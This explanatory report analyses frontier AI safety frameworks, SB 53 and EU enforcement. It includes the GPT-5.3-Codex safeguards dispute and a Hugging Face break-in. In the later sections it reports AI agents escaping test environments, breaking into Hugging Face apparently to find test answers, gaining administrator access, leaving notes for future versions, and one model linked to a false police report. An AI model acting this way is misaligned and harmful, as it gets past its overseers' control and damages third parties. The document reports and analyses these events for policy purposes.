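Frameworks that developers have revised since the legal duties began cover more subjects than the older ones, but their commitments are not clearly firmer. Nobody is known to have scored a compliance document against the text of SB 53 or the EU Code. The best available evidence is a detailed scoring of the older frameworks, usable as a baseline, and a count of what companies changed afterwards.

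### How the older frameworks scored

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies that had published frameworks under the Seoul pledge. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework earned 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if nothing was missing. A firm commitment ("we will") earned more than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

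Anthropic came first with 34%, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would have scored 54%.

Each company's total is the average of four equally weighted dimensions:

| Dimension | Median | Highest company | Best provisions combined |
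|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk identification** | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis and evaluation** | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| **Risk treatment** | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| **Risk governance** | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call risk analysis and evaluation the weakest dimension, although the median score for risk identification is a point lower. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept and which test results would trigger which safeguards. Ten of the twelve companies scored below 22% on it, and combining the companies' best provisions would raise the score to only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

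Governance had the most room for improvement, since other industries have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The EU Code recommends both roles, so a signatory that followed the recommendation and published the result would gain marks on criteria where most frameworks received none.

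These scores are for voluntary frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 from May 2025, xAI's framework from August and Google DeepMind's version 3.0 from September, all published before Newsom signed SB 53. Stelling and colleagues knew of Anthropic's compliance document when they revised the study in 2026, but kept to the Responsible Scaling Policy because they considered it "more comprehensive". This is slight evidence that the first required document covered less than the voluntary one. That may no longer be true, because Anthropic has since cut back the voluntary policy.

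The study also measures what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results. A company could earn marks for a threshold too high to ever be triggered, and a company with careful staff but a short document would score badly. SaferAI, which produced the study, had also helped G42 write the framework that ranked third.

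### What reviewers found in mid-2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The evidence came from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. In the section on safety frameworks, the experts used SaferAI's four dimensions, but each expert decided how much weight to give them. The institute then averaged the grades.

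| Company | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | B- |
| **OpenAI** | C+ |
| **Google DeepMind** | C |
| **Meta** | C- |
| **xAI** | D |
| **Alibaba, Z.ai** | D- |
| **DeepSeek, Mistral** | F |

The four companies at the bottom had no published framework. They include Z.ai (Zhipu.ai), for which the institute had recorded one in November 2025.

The institute found that the other five had published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that these "sometimes lack" quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override its safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because xAI had not defined who had the authority to act on them.

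The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

The index does not measure legal compliance. The reviewers received a summary of the relevant EU and state rules only as background. Their letter grades can't be compared with the earlier percentages to show whether a framework improved. Evidence collection ended six days after OpenAI published its compliance document and before xAI issued its June framework.

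Even less is known about whether frameworks reduce risk. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) called the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain" and wrote that it was "too early to assess in detail" what the new rules would change. The report came out in February, a month after SB 53 took effect. They also attributed the uncertainty to how little companies publish about following their frameworks and to the lack of standardised outside audits. Time alone won't solve those problems, and the first audits under the Illinois law are not due until 2028.

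### The argument that law sets a floor

Supporters of laws such as SB 53 argue that these laws set a minimum standard, because a large developer must always have a published framework and explain any material change to it, so it can't quietly drop its promises.

The legal minimum is close to what the leading companies were already doing. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies SB 53 would cover were "basically already doing these things". Stelling and colleagues had earlier compared industry practice with the EU Code's third draft and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of its safety measures. A low minimum can still be useful if competition would otherwise push companies below it.

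Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent". On this view, the act should have required companies to show that their safeguards work.

#### What companies changed

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, offers the best test of the floor argument so far. He compared the commitments in twelve pairs of successive frameworks one by one, and recorded which ones the company had strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document. Six of the revisions came after SB 53 took effect:

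| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| **Google DeepMind**, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| **Meta**, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| **Microsoft**, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| **Naver**, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| **xAI**, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| **All six** | 117 | 45 | 121 |
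| **The six earlier revisions** | 113 | 32 | 52 |

Companies added more than twice as many commitments in the later revisions, which fits the Future of Life Institute's finding that frameworks became fuller. Meta made nearly half of the additions, some of which closely follow SB 53. But companies loosened existing commitments far more often than they tightened them.

Almost half of the later weakenings were in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company keeps separate from its SB 53 framework. Without Anthropic, the share of changed promises that became weaker fell from 75% in the earlier revisions to 60% in the later ones. This drop would be expected if the law discouraged companies from weakening their promises in the documents it covers, but it is only weak evidence because the two groups contain different sets of companies. The count also gives trivial and important promises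 equal weight, so Meta's replacement of its promise to stop developing a critical model counts as just one of 81 changes.

#### Whether companies still drop promises quietly

Like SB 53, the EU Code requires companies to explain changes to their frameworks. The Code has them do this in a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. Zhu therefore checked what readers would learn about a revision from the company's own account alone. For 64% of the material changes, they would not learn what had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the company did not mention even the general kind of commitment affected.

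Companies failed to point out 70% of the promises they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. For example, OpenAI's 2023 framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". The 2025 version replaced this with a discretionary clause about outside testing, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog mentioned the change.

The laws have not clearly made such changes more visible. Companies failed to identify 60% of them in the revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the revisions after. Zhu does not conclude that the act made matters worse, because he had only three revisions from before it took effect and five from after.

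Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the only companies with revisions in both groups. Google's share fell from 75% to 48%, while the share for Anthropic's voluntary policy rose from 56% to 67%. Google's document is probably its SB 53 framework, so the act may have helped where it applied. But Google also switched from a prose announcement to an itemised list, which might explain the improvement.

xAI is missing from these percentages because it published no account of any revision. Its June 2026 framework contained 44 material changes. If that document replaced the one xAI wrote for California, the company owed the public a justification, and Zhu's search in September found none.

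Changes are harder to track in Anthropic's compliance document, which California can enforce, than in its voluntary policy, which the state generally can't. The compliance document's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has taken the three earlier texts off its website, so readers can't check its account of what changed. For most revisions of the voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit.

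These figures warrant some caution because language models did most of the coding and no other person coded the changes independently. When Zhu gave a sample to two other models, their codes often differed from his on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change, but the overall rates moved by only a few percentage points.

### The argument that liability rewards vagueness

California can penalize a developer for breaking commitments in its required framework, so a cautious lawyer would prefer "may" to "will" in that document and put ambitious commitments in a voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues gave frameworks higher marks for the firm wording that such a lawyer would remove.

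One clause in Google DeepMind's framework shows what this kind of change looks like. It concerns the safety case for a model:

| Version | Date | What happens to the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| **2.0** | February 2025 | It "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" |
| **3.0** | September 2025 | It "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |

Suppose Google releases a model in January, learns in March that attackers could misuse it in a new way, and does not update the safety case. Under the February wording, Google would have broken a promise. If SB 53 covered Google and this were its framework, California's Attorney General could sue. Under the September wording, Google could reply that it had not deemed an update necessary.

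The timing does not show that the law caused the change. Only the EU duties had begun by then, and they give companies less reason to avoid firm promises than SB 53 does, because breaking such a promise is not in itself an offence under the AI Act. Google may just have wanted more flexibility.

The same revision removed a number from one of Google's thresholds. Google had defined it as AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates", but dropped the "2x" and changed the comparison to "historical rates". Its announcement described the thresholds as sharpened. This is awkward for a signatory of the EU Code, which requires measurable risk tiers. The *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) criticises the Code for requiring these tiers and quantitative indicators without enough guidance on how to make them work. The public documents, at least, give little sign that the requirement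 has made thresholds more precise.

#### Vague wording came before liability

Companies were already writing vague frameworks when nobody could fine them for it, which is the main difficulty for the argument that liability causes vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" in most of the older frameworks, even for decisions as important as pausing development. Liability can't be the main reason for this earlier wording.

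xAI's documents also fit the argument poorly. By Zhu's count, the December 2025 revision, which xAI wrote to comply with SB 53, strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. That framework contained xAI's numerical limits, which disappeared only in the June document that credits the EU Code. Microsoft's unqualified promise to pause is also in a framework that names SB 53.

Ambitious promises appear in both voluntary policies and legally required frameworks. OpenAI keeps its strictest rule in its voluntary Preparedness Framework, while Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy to its compliance document. The move made them enforceable, but Anthropic's explanation of the new policy didn't mention it. Someone who read only the voluntary policy could easily have concluded that the audits had been dropped.

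Companies still have an incentive to be vague, and it may grow if California fines one for breaking a precise promise. So far, however, the floor argument has somewhat better support. Companies have added considerable material that the laws require, and no large developer is known to have withdrawn its framework. Companies were already loosening and hedging their promises before the laws existed, and they have continued to do so.

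The best direct test would be to score OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and its compliance document on the same 65 criteria. The two cover similar risks, but California can directly enforce only the compliance document. If that document lost most of its marks because of discretionary wording, the vagueness argument would look much stronger.

Zhu proposes preventing quiet changes by requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and state whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy would nearly meet this requirement, and Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, though not for version 3.0, the largest. The AI Office could compare versions itself without a new law, since signatories must send it every update. A list of changes would show readers when a company had replaced "will" with "may", but it would not make a vague promise firmer.

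## What happens when a developer is accused of breaking its framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the act took effect, and it depended on the meaning of one passage in OpenAI's framework. In November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a separate matter, the break-in at Hugging Face, apparently under older laws.

### The accusation over GPT-5.3-Codex

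OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026 and treated it as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three benchmarks that OpenAI used to test the model's hacking ability: professional-level puzzles, a test of how consistently it could exploit flaws in web applications, and simulated networks that it had to attack from start to finish.

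GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, although its 90% on the web test was only slightly above its predecessor's 87%. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it could have argued that the model fell short. It applied its cyber safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

Those safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing the model. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had left out another set, meant to prevent the model itself from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Nolan, OpenAI's framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk.

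OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to the system card, a developer needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify the intended meaning.

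### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the safeguards. A model that can't stay on a task for more than a few minutes has little chance of sabotaging a research project, however good it is at hacking. A company could reasonably reserve its protections against a rogue model for models that could act alone long enough to do damage.

But the framework, as Nolan describes it, ties the safeguards to high cyber risk, which supports the Midas Project's position. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who had also read the documents, wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

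Whether the framework already contained the autonomy condition could matter legally. If it did, even in badly worded form, the system card only explained it. If it didn't, OpenAI changed its framework on the day it launched the model. SB 53 required OpenAI to publish and justify any material change, and a sentence in a system card might not meet that requirement.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

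The system card provides some evidence for the Midas Project's claim. OpenAI promotes the model for "long-running tasks" and, in describing its hacking tests, credits it with "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". These phrases suggest that the question was close, but they don't prove the claim, since a model might work on a puzzle for hours and still be unable to pursue a plan for weeks.

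I think the weakest part of OpenAI's defence is that it used different standards of proof for hacking and autonomy. It assumed the model might be dangerous at hacking because it could not show otherwise, but it left the extra safeguards for autonomy off because the model "did not demonstrate" the ability. If OpenAI had applied the hacking standard to autonomy, its uncertainty about the autonomy tests would have been a reason to turn those safeguards on.

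A court would have to interpret a company's own document almost as it would a regulation. The act's good-faith exemption could cover OpenAI's public claim that it is complying, but not a breach of the framework itself.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little of companies. That leniency also makes the dispute hard to resolve, because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests used to decide whether it applied.

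Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It is unclear whether the office took the accusation further. The law firm article *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, says Bonta had planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. A case like this would need them because a lawyer can compare two passages of a framework but would struggle to judge a proxy test for autonomy.

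### The Hugging Face break-in and the states' first response

OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face on 21 July 2026. About 700 agents, AI programs that act with little human direction, took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's account of California's lawsuit in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They seem to have been looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

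On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office sent OpenAI a letter from the attorneys general of fifteen states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", and mentioned consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. None of the three states with frontier safety laws signed the letter. The fifteen states' own laws did not require a safety framework, so their attorneys general could not accuse OpenAI of breaking one and used more general laws instead.

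They asked OpenAI to keep eleven categories of records, covering earlier intrusions by its models, staff concerns about test safeguards, and notes that agents had apparently left for later versions of themselves. They also demanded that the company not punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop all internal evaluations that prompt models to attempt advanced attacks until it could show that it ran them in a controlled way.

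This last request conflicts with how safety frameworks work. A developer cannot find out whether a model has reached a threshold for cyber offence without having it attack something, and usually has to remove the safeguards that would make it refuse. If OpenAI had stopped all such tests and kept releasing models, it might have avoided another break-in, but it would no longer have known which models needed protection. The attorneys general left open the possibility of resuming tests, and their letter was a demand rather than a court order.

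### California's lawsuit

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the break-in and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. The California Attorney General's Office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that the state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

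The California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it kept strict control. The state also argues that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were already getting out and misusing other people's resources. OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

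The complaint also describes later discoveries, including an attack in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access to some of the company's critical systems. OpenAI told the state's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. No court has yet tested any of these allegations. If the obstruction allegation is true, it shows a limit of SB 53, which does not routinely give the state the testing records it would need to check a developer's conduct.

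#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what had happened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and set up a way to identify agents that act against its instructions or goals. Pusateri also said the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

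The claim that the problem is common has some support. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents at more than one developer. One is a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the complaint cites a news story that attributes it to an Anthropic model.

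But showing that the problem is shared does not refute the charge that OpenAI misled people about how well it was handling its own share. The difference between 80 incidents and 27 also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim that its effort is transparent. OpenAI may have used a narrower definition for the public count, or may still have been investigating the rest.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are harms to rights that a whole community shares. Neither the heading nor the opening paragraphs mention SB 53.

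A state can still include a breach of SB 53 in an unfair competition case without naming the act on the first page, because a business practice can be "unlawful" if it violates another statute. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, divides the unfair competition claim into creating a public nuisance, deceptive acts such as false statements about safety, and unfair acts such as developing very capable models without matching safeguards. A breach of SB 53 is not among them, so the suit probably does not depend on the act.

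The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53 makes breaking a published framework a violation in itself, but the complaint instead uses the alleged failure to help argue that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Some of those policies may never have been part of a published framework.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law, as used here |
|---|---|---|
| **What the state has to show** | The developer broke its framework, made a forbidden misleading statement, or failed to publish or report something | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
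| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation by each defendant |
| **What else the state is seeking** | – | Orders to change practices, repayment of money and surrender of profits |
| **Who can sue** | Only the Attorney General, for the fine | The Attorney General; the four nonprofits are suing too |

Fines are unlikely to explain the choice. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the unfair competition penalty would total $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. A court might reach a much larger sum by counting differently, for example by the number of people who received a misleading statement.

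The possibility of a court order better explains why Bonta is relying on the older law against deceptive business practices. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests models, and a fine under SB 53 would not do that. The older law also covers promises about ordinary security, while SB 53 bans misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and the developer's framework. The Hugging Face break-in was far from a catastrophe as SB 53 defines one.

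Third, the state may prefer not to argue about what a framework means. OpenAI had already practiced defending its framework's wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A judge could find that OpenAI ran dangerous experiments carelessly without deciding what "in conjunction with" means.

None of this establishes that OpenAI complied with SB 53, or that Bonta thinks it did, and he could add a claim under the act or bring a separate case. But it suggests that SB 53, though written for frontier AI, was not the most useful law available to Bonta, who enforces it, after a serious incident.

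### Models that are still in testing

The Hugging Face break-in, which involved an unreleased model, exposed a gap in SB 53. The act requires a framework to cover internal use, but it sets no minimum level of monitoring for models in training or testing.

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, posted a call for California to extend it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation, so that they would notice if a model broke into computer systems or read confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

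A legal duty to monitor tests would address what seems to have gone wrong in July. A company could be liable for going days without noticing that its agents were on the internet, even if they hurt no one. The duty would also apply to every large developer, including those that have promised less than OpenAI.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could create a "moat" around established companies. Monitoring staff, technology, policies and review committees cost money and slow development, which a large company can absorb more easily than a new one. OpenAI acknowledged that its new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had made an argument similar to Kimura's to Governor Newsom a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state rules.

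The criticism depends on who would have to comply. SB 53 exempts companies below its revenue threshold from the framework duty, so if California attached the monitoring rule to that duty, a start-up below the threshold would not have to pay for monitoring. The rule would become a barrier to smaller competitors if the legislature applied it to every frontier developer or lowered the thresholds. Kimura allowed that the protections might be necessary even if they also helped OpenAI, which seems right to me. Unmonitored testing is no safer because of OpenAI's motives, though those motives are a reason to read its proposed wording carefully.

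### How an accusation would work in Europe

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute happened before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. If it happened now, the exact wording of OpenAI's framework would matter less, because the AI Office would need to determine whether OpenAI had adequately assessed and reduced the risk. The office could demand the autonomy tests and judge them directly. It could find that a developer had not done enough even if the developer had followed its framework exactly.

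The Hugging Face break-in also came just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, which may make it harder to fine OpenAI for the break-in. But developers still have a duty to control systemic risks, and the Commission can now require them to change how they meet it.

It is unclear whether the AI Office has opened a case over the break-in or used its new powers against any developer. The Commission prefers to begin with compliance dialogues, and the law protects the trade secrets that developers disclose to it, so the public might not see its first steps against a company. A group like the Midas Project could complain to the AI Office and not learn the outcome for a long time.

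### Proposals for outside verification

The accusations against OpenAI have made it harder to let companies check their own frameworks. In their Carnegie Endowment report, published on 10 November, six days before California sued, Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a first step but argue that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen the supply of people and organisations able to evaluate frontier models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and its abilities might then grow very fast.

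They follow the "trust but verify" approach of California's 2025 expert report. Verification was weak in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because OpenAI disclosed its conclusion about autonomy but outsiders had no way to repeat the judgement behind it.

Finding enough independent checkers may be difficult, because few people have the right knowledge and the companies they would be checking can usually pay more than a state. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

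California legislators made a more specific proposal on 7 December. Assembly Bill 1, introduced by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would turn SB 53 into the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes its central idea as independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary that strongly supports the bill, lists several other changes:

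- It would strengthen enforcement and revise the penalties.
- It would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.
- It would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the same figure as the EU's.
- It has sections on emergency shutdown and on a new California Frontier AI Preparedness Center.

Bonta is a formal co-sponsor of the bill. He asked for a stronger law three weeks after suing OpenAI under older laws, which is perhaps the best evidence that he finds SB 53 inadequate. He is also co-sponsoring a more aggressive bill, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers can devote to AI research and could allow the government to cap how fast capabilities advance. Some OpenAI employees have publicly backed both bills, but that does not commit the company.

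Both bills are only proposals. Mowshowitz expects AB 1 to need technical fixes, and legislators may change it as much as they changed SB 53. The lower threshold will probably revive Kimura's objection, although Mowshowitz argues that the meaningful restrictions would apply only to frontier labs and would disadvantage OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

An auditor inside the company would have a clear advantage over the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. A yearly auditor would have arrived months after the GPT-5.3-Codex launch or the July break-in. An auditor inside OpenAI could have asked in February to see the autonomy tests before the release, and might have noticed in July that agents were getting out. But an auditor who works beside a company's staff every day may come to share their view of what is acceptable.

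Giving an auditor access would also leave one part of the February dispute unresolved. The auditor could have reported that the extra safeguards were off and that the evidence on autonomy was thin, but would still have had to decide whether high cyber risk alone required those safeguards before concluding that OpenAI had broken its framework.
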